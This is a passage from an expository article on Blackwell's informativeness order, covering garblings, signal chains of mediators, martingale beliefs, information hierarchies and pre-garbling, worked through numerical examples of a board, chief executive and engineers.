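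The condition that the weights use up the original probabilities rules out some beliefs that averaging alone would allow. The chief executive with two 75% readings believes 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, but no garbling can leave the engineers at 0.1 half of the time and at 0.9 the other half. The readings disagree 3/8 of the time, and whatever message the chief executive then sends pulls the engineers' belief towards 0.5. Kim and Obara show that, with finitely many messages, dropping the condition gives exactly their looser order, the weighted garbling. In this example, the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 must each be multiplied by 8/5 to rise from 5/16 to 1/2, so the two readings always add at least 5/8 as much to the expected payoff as a 90% signal does. In the guessing problem they add exactly 5/8 as much, 0.25 against 0.40.

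The condition holds automatically in one case. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, proves that if the original signal has as many messages as there are states, and none of the resulting beliefs is redundant, it is enough to check that every new belief is a weighted average of the old ones. Suppose that one of three suppliers is a fraud, each with probability 1/3, and the board names the right one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. The chief executive then gives the named supplier a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. No average of these beliefs puts any supplier below 0.2. Conversely, every belief distribution that averages to the prior and never puts a supplier below 0.2 can be produced by some garbling. Liu's formula for the matrix has the same form as the one above, with likelihood ratios to a reference state in place of posteriors.

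Most garblings require the mediator to randomise. Without randomising, the chief executive, who receives one of two messages, can only keep them distinct, which leaves the engineers' belief at 0.1 or 0.9, or send the same message every time, which leaves it at 0.5. Sinander (2026), in *Not Strassen's theorem*, explicitly assumes a source of randomness independent of the state and notes that economists usually leave this assumption unstated.

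Sinander's main complaint is that people often attribute the converse to a theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965. Strassen's theorem shows that if one distribution is a contraction of another, then *some* pair of random quantities has those distributions and is linked by averaging. The board's message has already fixed one of these quantities, so a mediator cannot choose both and instead needs a random message to attach to the existing belief. With finitely many messages, this extra step only requires dividing by P(m) in the formula for G, but the general case needs a proof. Sinander gives one and finds versions of the result in Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya (1929), Blackwell (1951) and a 2014 working paper by Anton Kolotilin, but does not settle whom to credit.

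### The two-state picture

With two states, a belief is a single number, so a curve can represent each belief distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that the belief is at most x. The *integrated distribution function* at x is the area under F from 0 to x. This area equals the average amount by which the belief falls short of x, counting zero when the belief is above x.

For the board's signal, the curve is flat at zero up to 0.1, climbs with slope 1/2 to a height of 0.4 at 0.9, and then climbs with slope 1 to a height of 0.5 at the right-hand end. For the 80% mediator, it stays at zero until 0.26, climbs with slope 1/2 to 0.24 at 0.74, and then climbs with slope 1 to the same endpoint. All such curves for this prior end at 0.5 because the average belief is the same. The mediator's curve never goes above the board's. Sinander's definition of a mean-preserving contraction requires only that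 the two curves have equal endpoints and that the contracted curve is nowhere above the original.

If the engineers hear nothing, their belief is always 0.5, and the curve is zero up to 0.5 and then climbs with slope 1. Every convex curve between this one and the board's is the curve of some garbling of the board's signal. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) combines this way of drawing distributions, which Rothschild and Stiglitz used in 1970, with Blackwell's theorem. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) shows that when a rule sets a minimum quality for reports, the permitted reports correspond to the convex curves between two boundaries, where the lower boundary is the curve of the least informative report allowed.

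Suppose an investment gains 1 − x if the project is sound and loses x if it is not, so it breaks even at a belief of x. A signal raises the expected payoff by the height of its curve at x minus the height of the no-information curve at x.

The two mediators' curves cross, so neither signal is a garbling of the other. The curve for the mediator who hides half of the bad news is zero up to 0.1, rises with slope 1/4 to 0.133 at 0.633, and then has slope 1. It is above the 80% mediator's curve from 0.1 to 0.42, below it from 0.42 to 0.74, and level with it after that. An investment that gains 3 if the project is sound and loses 1 if it is not breaks even at a belief of 0.25. The 80% mediator doesn't help with this decision, because the engineers' belief never falls below 0.26. The other mediator lets some bad news through, which raises the expected payoff by 0.15. The 80% mediator is better for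 guessing the state, where the break-even belief is 0.5.

QuantEcon explains why these simple investments are enough to settle the comparison. Every convex function of one number is a straight line plus a mixture of functions that are zero up to some threshold and then rise in a straight line. The first straight line doesn't affect the comparison because the averages are equal. The test does not extend to three states, as the example of the naming and clearing signals showed.

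### An explicit garbling for a continuum of beliefs

A chief executive with a lot of evidence might hold any belief between 0 and 1, so there is no finite matrix to fill in. *Constructive Blackwell's Theorem*, by Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, gives a method for this case. Its theorem is about a numerical state and a receiver's posterior mean of that state. We can apply it here by treating the chief executive's belief as the state, because the averaging formula shows that the engineers' belief is the posterior mean of the chief executive's belief.

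In this construction, a mediator with belief t draws a message s uniformly between 0 and h(t), where h never decreases. A receiver who hears s learns that t is high enough for h(t) to be at least s, so larger messages are better news.

To find h, draw the integrated curves of the original and target distributions. At each t, take the tangent to the original curve and follow it to the right until it meets the target curve, at a point T. Let α(t) be the slope of the target curve at T minus the slope of the original curve at t. Then

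h(t) = α(t) × exp(∫ dF₀(x) / α(x)),

where F₀ is the distribution function of the original beliefs and the integral runs from any fixed interior point to t. The theorem requires that no single original belief has positive probability and that the target curve is strictly below the original between the endpoints.

Suppose the chief executive's belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the target distribution for the engineers has the hump-shaped density 6x(1 − x). The formula gives h(t) = t^1.5, up to an irrelevant constant factor. Engineers who hear s then believe that the project is sound with probability the cube root of s.

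If the target is instead a belief of 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, h is a step, equal to 1/4 for beliefs up to 1/3 and to 1 above that. In effect, the chief executive always says "no" when their belief is below 1/3, and when it is above 1/3 says "no" a quarter of the time and "yes" otherwise. Arieli and colleagues contrast this with a chief executive who says "no" for beliefs between 1/12 and 7/12 and "yes" for all others. The engineers again end up at 1/3 or 2/3 equally often, but a chief executive who is almost certain that the project is unsound now leaves them at 2/3. Engineers deciding for themselves have no reason to prefer either garbling, but someone who cares what the engineers believe when the project is bad does.

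With more than two states, a posterior mean contains less information than the full posterior. Suppose a project will earn 0, 1 or 2 million, each with probability 1/3, and a signal reveals only whether it will earn exactly 1 million. Expected earnings are 1 million after either message, the same as with no signal, but someone betting on exactly 1 million would pay to see the signal. This difference can affect whether a theorem holds. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) has two theorems that compare signals by their posterior means, and only one stays true if Blackwell's order is used instead.

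### A receiver who does not know about the garbling

The averaging formula, like the research on persuasion that Kamenica (2019) surveys, assumes a receiver who understands how the information comes about.

Suppose instead that the chief executive hides half of the bad news and the engineers think that every message comes straight from the board. They hear "yes" three-quarters of the time and then hold a belief of 0.9. They hear "no" a quarter of the time and then hold a belief of 0.1. Their average belief is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, which differs from the prior of 0.5. Their belief distribution is therefore not Bayes plausible in the sense of Kamenica and Gentzkow.

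The report can leave these engineers worse off than if they had received none. For example, without a report they would decline an investment that gains 1 if the project is sound and loses 2 if it is not. After a "yes" they accept it, expecting a payoff of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, but the true expected payoff is 0.633 − 0.733 = −0.1. Engineers who know about the chief executive's habit still decline and lose nothing.

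Engineers can misread the reports and still hold beliefs with the correct average. Suppose the mediator relays the board's report correctly 80% of the time, but the engineers treat what they hear as the board's own report. They believe 0.9 half of the time and 0.1 the other half, which averages 0.5, but only 74% of the projects they are 90% sure of turn out to be sound. Their mistaken belief distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the correct one, so they are overconfident in both directions and the errors cancel in the average. To catch this error, someone has to compare the beliefs with how the projects turned out.

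Too much suspicion also distorts beliefs. If the chief executive faithfully relays what the board says but the engineers assume that half of the bad news goes missing, a "yes" raises their belief only to 0.633 instead of 0.9. Their beliefs then average 0.367.

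## Which sequences of beliefs a chain can produce

Put the team leader back between the chief executive and the engineers, and let the team leader be a second 80% mediator. The chief executive hears the board and gets a report that is right with probability 0.90. The team leader gets one that is right with probability 0.74. For the engineers, the probability is

0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

With an even prior, the chief executive's belief is 0.1 or 0.9, the team leader's is 0.26 or 0.74, and the engineers' is 0.356 or 0.644. This is one possible sequence of belief distributions, and a single condition determines which sequences are possible.

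### A garbling of a garbling

Multiplying the two mediators' matrices gives the link between the board and the engineers:

| G₂G₁ | board says "yes" | board says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| engineers hear "yes" | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| engineers hear "no" | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The engineers hear what the board said if both mediators relay it correctly (probability 0.64) or both reverse it (0.04). Two mediators who are each 80% accurate therefore act like one who is 68% accurate, which again gives 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.644.

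The product of two garbling matrices is always a garbling matrix. Its entries are sums of products of probabilities, so none is negative. The column for message m sums to 1 because the second mediator sends something whatever the first one sends:

Σ over m″ of Σ over m′ of G₂(m″ | m′) G₁(m′ | m) = Σ over m′ of G₁(m′ | m) = 1.

We can cut a signal chain after any step k and write the receiver's signal as (Gₙ … Gₖ₊₁)(Gₖ … G₁X). The second bracket is the signal at step k and the first bracket is a garbling applied to it, so the receiver's signal is a garbling of every earlier signal. The receiver's belief distribution is therefore a mean-preserving contraction of the distribution at every earlier step.

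Two signals that are not comparable therefore cannot both appear in the same chain. If the chief executive learns only the result of the stress test, no line of mediators can give the engineers the pilot's signal.

### Beliefs read backwards

A sequence of random quantities is a *martingale* if the expected next value always equals the present one, whatever the earlier values were. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is the usual example. The beliefs in a signal chain form a martingale when read from the receiver back to the sender.

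Suppose the engineers hear "yes" and so believe 0.644. Four things could have happened further up the line:

| Chief executive heard | Team leader heard | Probability given the engineers' "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" (belief 0.9) | "yes" (belief 0.74) | 0.64 |
| "no" (belief 0.1) | "yes" (belief 0.74) | 0.16 |
| "yes" (belief 0.9) | "no" (belief 0.26) | 0.04 |
| "no" (belief 0.1) | "no" (belief 0.26) | 0.16 |

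The team leader's expected belief is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644, and the chief executive's is 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.1 = 0.644. If the engineers also learned that the team leader had heard "yes", they would expect the chief executive's belief to be 0.74, the same as the team leader's.

To prove this in general, let qₖ be the belief of a person who hears message mₖ. If this person also hears every later message, mₖ₊₁ to mₙ, the belief is still qₖ, because by the Markov property the later messages add nothing new about the state. For the same reason, a person who hears only mₖ₊₁ to mₙ believes qₖ₊₁. Nobody can expect more information to move their belief in a particular direction, so the expected value of qₖ given mₖ₊₁ to mₙ is qₖ₊₁.

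We can extend the sequence at both ends by putting the prior before the receiver's belief and the truth (0 or 1) after the first mediator's belief. One possible path in the company is 0.5, 0.644, 0.74, 0.9, 1.

The martingale property fails down the chain. A chief executive who believes 0.9 expects the team leader's belief to be 0.644 and the engineers' to be 0.68 × 0.644 + 0.32 × 0.356 = 0.552. The 0.644 matches the engineers' posterior only because the example is symmetric. Someone who knows the board's message should expect beliefs further down the chain to be closer to the prior, while someone at the bottom should expect beliefs further up to equal their own on average.

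### The condition on the whole list

A chain can produce a given sequence of belief distributions, one for each person who receives a message, if and only if the first distribution averages to the prior and each later one is a mean-preserving contraction of the one before. Arieli and colleagues give this condition in an appendix to their paper on mediators.

This becomes a single rule if the list starts with someone who sees the state itself and so always believes 0 or 1. Every distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior is a contraction of this person's distribution. The proof applies Blackwell's one-link result at each step.

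If a chain produces the list of belief distributions, the first distribution averages to the prior because posteriors always do. Each later distribution is a contraction of the one before it because each belief after a link is an average of the beliefs before it.

For the converse, we build a chain starting with the sender. Let μ(q) be the probability that the first distribution gives to belief q. In state θ, the sender reports q with probability μ(q) q(θ) / p(θ). These probabilities sum to 1 because the distribution averages to the prior p, and by Bayes' rule a person who hears q reported has belief q. Next, we take a garbling matrix that turns the first distribution into the second, which exists because the second is a contraction of the first. We do the same for every later link. Each matrix depends only on the distributions before and after its link, so we can choose the matrices separately.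 Each mediator uses fresh randomness, so the Markov property holds.

Take a list in which the chief executive believes 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the team leader believes 0.8 with probability 0.4 and 0.3 with probability 0.6, and the engineers believe 0.7 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3. The first link is the garbling worked out earlier for beliefs of 0.8 and 0.3. For the second link, 0.7 is an average of 0.8 and 0.3 with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The team leader produces the engineers' beliefs by sending the encouraging message with probability (1/3 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 2/3 when believing 0.8, and (1/3 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 1/9 when believing 0.3.

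A chain may be unable to produce a sequence of belief distributions even if every distribution is a contraction of the first. Suppose the chief executive believes 0.1 or 0.9, the team leader 0.26 or 0.74 equally often, and the engineers 0.1 with probability 1/4 and 0.633 with probability 3/4. The engineers' distribution averages to 1/2, and a mediator who hides half of the bad news could produce it directly from the board's signal. But the team leader cannot produce it, because no average of 0.26 and 0.74 is as low as 0.1.

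With two states, a chain can produce a given sequence of belief distributions exactly when their integrated distribution functions, which are convex curves, have the same endpoints and each lies nowhere above the one before it.

### What the list leaves open

The list records how often each person holds each belief, but not who holds which belief at the same time. Suppose the board can send any of four messages, which leave the chief executive believing 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1, each with probability 1/4. The team leader is to believe 0.3 or 0.7, each with probability 1/2. Here are two chief executives who would achieve this:

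- A *merging* chief executive sends "no" at beliefs 0 and 0.6, and "yes" at 0.4 and 1. The pairs average to 0.3 and 0.7.
- A *mixing* chief executive reports whether the belief is above or below 1/2, but reverses the report one time in six. A true report would leave the team leader at 0.2 or 0.8. With the reversals, a "no" gives 5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.3.

A team leader who hears "no" believes 0.3 in either case, but has different ideas about the chief executive:

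| Chief executive's belief | Probability after "no" from the merging chief executive | Probability after "no" from the mixing chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 5/12 |
| 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/12 |

With the merging chief executive, the team leader knows that the chief executive cannot be sure that the project is sound, and the board knows from its own message exactly what the team leader believes. With the mixing chief executive, the team leader can't exclude any of the chief executive's four possible beliefs, and the board knows only which of two beliefs the team leader probably holds. The chief executive and the team leader lean opposite ways half of the time with merging and a sixth of the time with mixing. Other garblings give the same two distributions of beliefs with any frequency of disagreement from 10% to 50%. It is 10% when the chief executive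 reports beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 truthfully as "no" and "yes" but reverses the report one time in five when certain.

This matters if the team leader has to decide whether to go back to the chief executive for a second conversation, or if the board wants to predict what the team leader will do. It makes no difference to a team leader who just acts on the report, or to anyone further down the chain, because the later distributions have to be contractions of the same distribution.

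The list does determine some things about the pair of beliefs. Given the team leader's belief, the chief executive's belief averages to that same value, so the average squared gap between them equals the difference between their variances, here 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09. Under the merging garbling, the two beliefs always differ by exactly 0.3, and under the mixing one they differ by 0.1, 0.3 or 0.7. The list also determines how likely each person is to hold each belief in each state. When the project is unsound, for example, the team leader believes 0.7 with probability 0.3 under either garbling. Similarly, the two garblings of Arieli and colleagues that leave the engineers at 1/3 or 2/3 give the engineers the same distribution of beliefs when the project is bad, but different distributions when the chief executive's evidence is bad.

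In the running example, the list determines how likely each of the chief executive's beliefs is. There are only two possible beliefs, 0.1 and 0.9, and only one pair of weights averages them to 0.74.

Even there, the list does not show that the people are in a chain. The independent consultant who is right 74% of the time has the same belief distribution as the team leader, but the chief executive's belief does not average to the consultant's, so the martingale property fails.

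In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) study which combinations of beliefs about a two-state question are possible when people's signals can be related in any way. Each person's beliefs must average to the prior, but that is not sufficient. For example, Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 rules out one person believing 1/5 in exactly the cases where another believes 2/5, because both beliefs would have to equal the frequency of the state in those cases. With an even prior, the lowest possible covariance between two people's beliefs is −1/32. In a chain the covariance can't be negative, because by the martingale property it equals the variance of the less informed person's belief. For the chief executive and the team leader in the running example, it is 0.058.

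### Knowing everything the other person knows

The mediator who sends a message knows what the next person has heard. The chief executive does not know what the consultant has heard, although the chief executive's signal is Blackwell more informative than the consultant's. So "better informed" can mean that one person's information is more accurate, or that one person knows everything the other knows and perhaps more.

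Green and Stokey (1978), in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*, connect the two meanings. They describe a person's information as a *partition*, which divides everything that could have happened, including chance events, into groups of possibilities that the person cannot tell apart. If one person's partition subdivides another's, the first person knows everything the second knows. They prove that whenever signal A is Blackwell more informative than signal B, there is a model in which A's owner knows everything B's owner knows and each owner has the same belief distribution as before.

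The construction gives A's owner a pair of messages, the original and a garbled copy, and gives B's owner only the copy. The copy depends only on the original and on chance, so it adds no information about the state, and A's owner keeps the same beliefs. In the consultant example, this replaces an independent expert with an 80% mediator whose words the chief executive overhears. The chief executive must then distinguish four pairs. Green and Stokey give a numerical example, also with two messages and a two-message garbling, in which no model with only three pairs would work.

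The replacement is harmless if we care only about how accurate each person is, but not if someone might combine the two sources, because only the consultant adds anything to the board's message. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, therefore treat a signal's correlation with other signals as part of its definition. They find that one signal is at least as valuable as another for every decision, whatever other signals the person has, only if each of its messages either reveals the state or determines which message the other signal sent.

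For a chain, we can repeat Green and Stokey's construction from the bottom up. The engineers have m₂, the team leader has m₁ and m₂, and the chief executive has m₀, m₁ and m₂. We used the same construction to prove the martingale property. In any chain, we can therefore model the better informed as knowing everything that the less informed know.

### Where two lines of command meet

Organisations can branch, leaving some pairs of people unranked. In *Information Hierarchies*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2022) consider any ranking, with or without unranked pairs. They give each person a belief distribution that is a mean-preserving spread of the distribution of anyone ranked lower. They then ask whether some set of signals can always produce these distributions while letting each person know everything that those ranked lower know.

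The ranking forms a graph, with a line between two people when one is ranked above the other and nobody comes between them. The answer is yes for every choice of belief distributions exactly when this graph is a *forest*, meaning that at most one path connects any two people. A chain is a forest, and so is a hierarchy with a chief executive above two separate teams.

In a forest, we can add people one at a time so that each newcomer is joined to at most one person already placed. A newcomer ranked above that person gets a more detailed signal, by Green and Stokey's theorem. A newcomer ranked below gets a garbled copy of that person's message, and everyone higher up gets the copy too. Brooks and colleagues prove that we can draw the copy without changing any higher-ranked person's beliefs about the state. If the graph has a loop, some newcomer will be joined to two people already placed, and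 a message that suits one of them may not suit the other.

The counterexample is a diamond-shaped hierarchy. A chief executive oversees a finance manager and a production manager, neither of whom outranks the other, and both managers supervise the same engineer. The prior gives each state equal probability.

| Person | Beliefs (probability) |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0 (3/8), 1/2 (1/4), 1 (3/8) |
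| Finance manager | 1/6 (1/2), 1/3 (1/8), 1 (3/8) |
| Production manager | 0 (3/8), 2/3 (1/8), 5/6 (1/2) |
| Engineer | 1/6 (1/2), 5/6 (1/2) |

Each person's distribution of beliefs is a spread of the distributions below it. Splitting the engineer's belief of 5/6 into 1 (with probability 3/4) and 1/3 (with probability 1/4) gives the finance manager's distribution. Splitting the engineer's belief of 1/6 into 0 (with probability 3/4) and 2/3 (with probability 1/4) gives the production manager's.

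Suppose the chief executive knows everything that both managers know, and each manager knows everything that the engineer knows. Beliefs then form a martingale up each side of the diamond. On the occasions when the engineer believes 1/6, each manager's belief therefore averages 1/6, and so does the chief executive's.

The finance manager's belief must average 1/6 on these occasions, and since it is never below 1/6, it must be exactly 1/6. The chief executive is certain that the project is sound whenever the finance manager is. Each of them is certain of this with probability 3/8, so the chief executive is certain only when the finance manager is. The chief executive therefore never believes 1 when the engineer believes 1/6.

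The production manager never believes more than 5/6, and so must believe 5/6 whenever the engineer does. Each believes 5/6 with probability 1/2, so the production manager can believe 2/3 only when the engineer believes 1/6. By the argument used for the finance manager, the chief executive believes 0 only when the production manager does. When the production manager believes 2/3, the chief executive must therefore believe 1/2 or 1. These beliefs must average 2/3, so the chief executive believes 1 a third of the time. The production manager believes 2/3 with probability 1/8, so on the production side the probability that the engineer believes 1/6 and the chief executive believes 1 is 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24.

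The two sides give 0 and 1/24 for the same probability, so no such signals exist. Any three of these four people could have such signals, because removing one person breaks the loop. All four can hold these belief distributions if they get their information separately, but they can't all know what the people below them know. Brooks and colleagues credit Nicolas Juillet with a similar diamond, published in 2016 in probability theory.

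The forest condition is the same under two weaker requirements, because the proof uses only the martingale property. In one, superiors need to know only their subordinates' beliefs. In the other, the subordinates' messages need only be redundant for the superiors.

The number of states matters when two superiors each oversee the same two subordinates. With two states, we can always find signals that fit the ranking and the belief distributions. Blackwell's order is then a lattice, so we can add an imaginary person between the superiors and the subordinates, with the least informative signal that is still better than both subordinates' signals. This makes the graph a forest. With three states there may be no such signal, and Brooks and colleagues give belief distributions that no signals can produce under this ranking. In their example, each subordinate is left at the prior half of the time.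 One superior's information would require that the two are never at the prior together, while the other's would require that whenever one is at the prior, the other is too.

The theorem also limits what an observer can infer from a record of someone's belief distribution after each possible combination of information sources. A Bayesian's beliefs average to the prior and spread out as sources are added. With two sources, any record that meets both conditions could come from a Bayesian, but with three or more, some records that meet them could not.

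### When only the average is on record

Many receivers care about a single number, such as a project's expected earnings, and it is natural to track that number and not the full belief. If nothing else is fixed, the list condition still works. By Volker Strassen's theorem for sequences, distributions of posterior means that contract at each step are the distributions of some martingale, and joining neighbouring pairs gives a chain. (Sinander's objection to citing Strassen doesn't arise here, since nobody's message is fixed in advance.)

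*Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (Sorokin, 2026) considers a receiver who already has some information and is about to learn more. The distribution of the receiver's final posterior means must be a spread of the distribution of the initial ones and a contraction of the distribution of the state. Sorokin shows that these necessary conditions are often not sufficient.

Suppose earnings are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 million. The engineers have already heard "low" if earnings are below 0.4 million and "high" if they are above 0.6 million, with a coin toss in between. They expect earnings of 0.26 million after "low" and 0.74 million after "high". No further message can move these estimates to 0.25 and 0.75 million, each half of the time, although that target passes both tests. Telling an uninformed person which half of the range contains the earnings would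 produce exactly those estimates, and 0.26 is an average of 0.25 and 0.75 with weights 0.98 and 0.02. But engineers who heard "low" know that earnings are at most 0.6 million, so no message can raise their estimate to 0.75 million. They would all have to end at 0.25 million, and their estimates would then not average 0.26 million.

A chain can produce this list of means if we can choose everyone's signal. For example, the chief executive could learn which half contains the earnings and misreport it 2% of the time, so the engineers would expect earnings of 0.26 or 0.74. Their expectations would have the same distribution as under the original rule, where they heard "low" or "high", but they would have different information.

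The failure can also occur when receivers can't rule out any level of earnings, as in another of Sorokin's examples. The target reveals earnings in the top and bottom quarters and keeps all the estimates for the middle half within 0.0025 of 0.5. This target passes both tests but is incompatible with what nine-tenths of the receivers already believe.

Sorokin proves that when every level of earnings in the range is possible, the two tests are sufficient only if the receiver's initial information is just which interval earnings fall in, where an interval may be a single point. "Below half a million" would qualify, but the noisy "low" does not. For any other initial information, a whole region of targets passes both tests but cannot be reached, so adjusting a target slightly may not make it reachable.

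The problem does not arise when we track full beliefs, because further messages can produce any mean-preserving spread of a person's current belief distribution, whatever that person knows now. With two states, such as the project being sound or unsound, the posterior mean of θ determines the full belief, so the simple test is valid.

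## Why the order and position of garblings matter

Swapping two mediators in a signal chain usually changes the receiver's beliefs, even if each mediator treats the messages it receives in the same way as before. For example, suppose the board knows the state and always reports it truthfully, and the prior is still 1/2. One mediator is the 80% mediator. The other, the *suppressor*, passes on all good news and turns half of the bad news into good.

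### Swapping two mediators

If the 80% mediator hears the board and then briefs the suppressor, the suppressor's belief is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the suppressor passes on half of the "no" messages. If the order is reversed, the suppressor hears the board and the 80% mediator briefs the engineers.

| Who briefs the engineers | Belief after "no" (probability) | Belief after "yes" (probability) |
|---|---|---|
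| the suppressor | 0.2 (0.25) | 0.6 (0.75) |
| the 80% mediator | 0.286 (0.35) | 0.615 (0.65) |

When the suppressor briefs the engineers, every "no" they hear was already a "no" from the 80% mediator, so it is as reliable as that mediator made it. When the 80% mediator briefs them, a "no" can arise in two ways. The suppressor sends "no" with probability 0.25, always for an unsound project, and the mediator relays it with probability 0.8, which contributes 0.20. The suppressor sends "yes" with probability 0.75, and the mediator reverses a fifth of these messages, which contributes 0.15. Two-thirds of the "yes" messages concern sound projects, so sound projects account for 0.10 of the 0.35 total probability of a "no". Engineers who hear "no" therefore believe the project is sound with probability 0.10 / 0.35 = 0.286.

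Neither order is Blackwell more informative than the other. The receiver's belief is either 0.2 or 0.6 when the suppressor speaks last, and either 0.286 or 0.615 when the 80% mediator speaks last. A garbling leaves the receiver with averages of the original beliefs, but no average of the first pair reaches 0.615 and no average of the second falls to 0.2. So each order is better for some decision. An investment that gains 3 if the project is sound and loses 1 if it is not is worth avoiding only when the engineers' belief is below 0.25. The report adds 0.05 to its expected payoff if the suppressor speaks last and nothing if the mediator does. An investment that gains 7 or loses 11 is worth making only when their belief is above 0.611, so the report adds 0.05 if the mediator speaks last and nothing if the suppressor does. The two orders are equally useful for guessing the state, with a 65% chance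 of being right.

We can describe the 80% mediator as someone who passes on the message with probability 0.6 and otherwise reports a coin toss, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The suppressor passes on the message with probability 0.5 and otherwise automatically says "yes". The board's message gets through both with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in either order. The order changes what the engineers hear the rest of the time, because the last mediator's substitute always reaches them, while an earlier mediator's substitute reaches them only if the last mediator passes it on. With the suppressor last, the engineers hear an automatic "yes" 50% of the time and a coin toss 20% of the time. With the 80% mediator last, they hear a coin toss 40% of the time and an automatic "yes" 30% of the time.

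This description fits any two-message mediator who is at least as likely to say "yes" after hearing "yes" as after hearing "no". Two such mediators can swap places without effect exactly when they use the same filler or one of them never uses any. For example, two people who are each as likely to misreport a "yes" as a "no" are interchangeable, even if one errs much more often than the other. Two suppressors who hide different shares of the bad news are also interchangeable.

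### Noise in the middle that helps the receiver

Making a mediator in the middle of the chain less reliable can help the engineers, even though adding a mediator has never helped them in the examples so far.

Suppose the company has three standard replies to a proposal: "approved", "approved with reservations" and "referred back". The board marks sound projects "approved" and unsound ones "approved with reservations", and never uses "referred back". The chief executive sends a reply to the team leader, who tells the engineers to go ahead after either kind of approval and to wait after "referred back". If the chief executive forwards the board's reply unchanged, the engineers always hear "go ahead", so their belief that the project is sound stays at 1/2.

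If the faithful chief executive is replaced with one who refers back 10% of the approved projects and 90% of those approved with reservations, and forwards everything else as plain "approved", the engineers hear "wait" for 10% of sound projects and 90% of unsound ones. Their belief that a project is sound is then 0.1 or 0.9, each half of the time. They know as much as if they had heard the 90% signal directly, whereas they learned nothing from the faithful chief executive.

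The team leader loses information, going from certainty about the state under the faithful chief executive to a belief of 0.1 or 0.9 under the noisy one. The engineers gain because the team leader passes on only the distinction between referral and approval, and the noisy chief executive moves some of the board's information into that distinction.

This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem. Let X be the board's signal, G₂ the team leader's garbling and H the chief executive's noise. By the theorem, HX is no better than X, but the engineers compare G₂X with G₂HX, in which H is applied before G₂. The theorem would also make G₂HX no better than G₂X if some garbling K satisfied G₂HX = KG₂X, because the chief executive's noise would then be equivalent to noise added after the team leader. No such K exists here, because the columns of G₂X are all the same, so the columns of KG₂X are too, while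 those of G₂HX differ.

Noise added after the last mediator can never help the receiver, whatever came before it. We can be sure that earlier noise won't help only if it is equivalent to noise added at the end. Noise between mediators who are each 80% accurate meets this condition, because symmetric errors have the same effect in any order.

The noisy chief executive is useful only because the board writes reports that the team leader cannot relay. If the board marked unsound projects "referred back", a faithful chief executive would let it inform the engineers perfectly. More generally, a sender who is free to choose X can match any result of a noisy chief executive by adding the noise H to the reports in advance and sending them through a faithful one. Kosenko's model differs from this example because its sender reacts to the mediator.

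### Garbling the input of a signal

The team leader's rule is itself a signal, with the chief executive's message as its state. So the chief executive garbled the signal's input, which is called *pre-garbling*, whereas Blackwell's theorem deals with garbling the output.

The simplest pre-garbling swaps the inputs. If the truthful board speaks only to the suppressor, the engineers learn exactly as much as from the stress test. If an assistant reverses every message on its way to the suppressor, and everyone knows it, the suppressor hides half of the good news instead, and the engineers learn as much as from the pilot. Blackwell's order does not rank those two tests, so reversing the messages helps with some decisions and harms others. In *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order*, swapping a signal's inputs likewise raises the expected payoff from 1.40 to 1.45, because the receiver earns 2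 for matching one state and only 1 for matching the other.

A swap loses no information, so it is not very surprising that it can help. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* shows that the receiver can also be better off when the input loses information. One of its examples can be put in terms of a project that is equally likely to be cancelled, sound or unsound. Funding the project gains 1 if it is sound, loses 1 if it is unsound, and makes no difference if it is cancelled. An office check reveals only whether the project is cancelled or live. A live project is as likely to be sound as unsound, so funding it has an expected payoff of 0, and the check is worthless.

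Suppose the check works from a form filled in by a clerk who knows only whether the project is unsound. If it is, the clerk writes "unsound". Otherwise, the clerk tosses a coin and writes "cancelled" or "sound". The check now reports "cancelled" for half of the cancelled projects, half of the sound ones and none of the unsound ones. A report of "cancelled" has become a safe reason to fund, because the project is certainly not unsound and has an even chance of being sound. This is worth 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The mutual information between the report and the state has meanwhile fallen from 0.918 bits to 0.252. (Asking the clerk directly would be better still, and is worth 1/3. The puzzle matters only when that isn't possible.)

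A signal that is already informative can also become more valuable to a receiver when its input is garbled. Let a machine be off with probability 3/8, faulty with probability 3/8 and working with probability 1/4. The operator earns 1 for repairing a faulty machine or running a working one, and nothing otherwise. A lamp never lights when the machine is off, lights two-thirds of the time when it is faulty and always lights when it is working. A lit lamp leaves "faulty" and "working" equally likely, and the operator's expected payoff is 3/8. If someone randomly swaps "off" and "faulty" half the time before the lamp reads the machine's condition, the lamp lights a third of the time in both. It now identifies off machines less well, which doesn't matter to the operator, but it distinguishes faulty machines from working ones better, so the expected payoff rises to 1/2.

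There are limits to what pre-garbling can do:

- It cannot make a signal strictly better for every decision, if all of the signal's inputs can occur. The chief executive could help the engineers with every decision only because the board never used the reply "referred back". If the board had used all three replies, some decision would have suffered.
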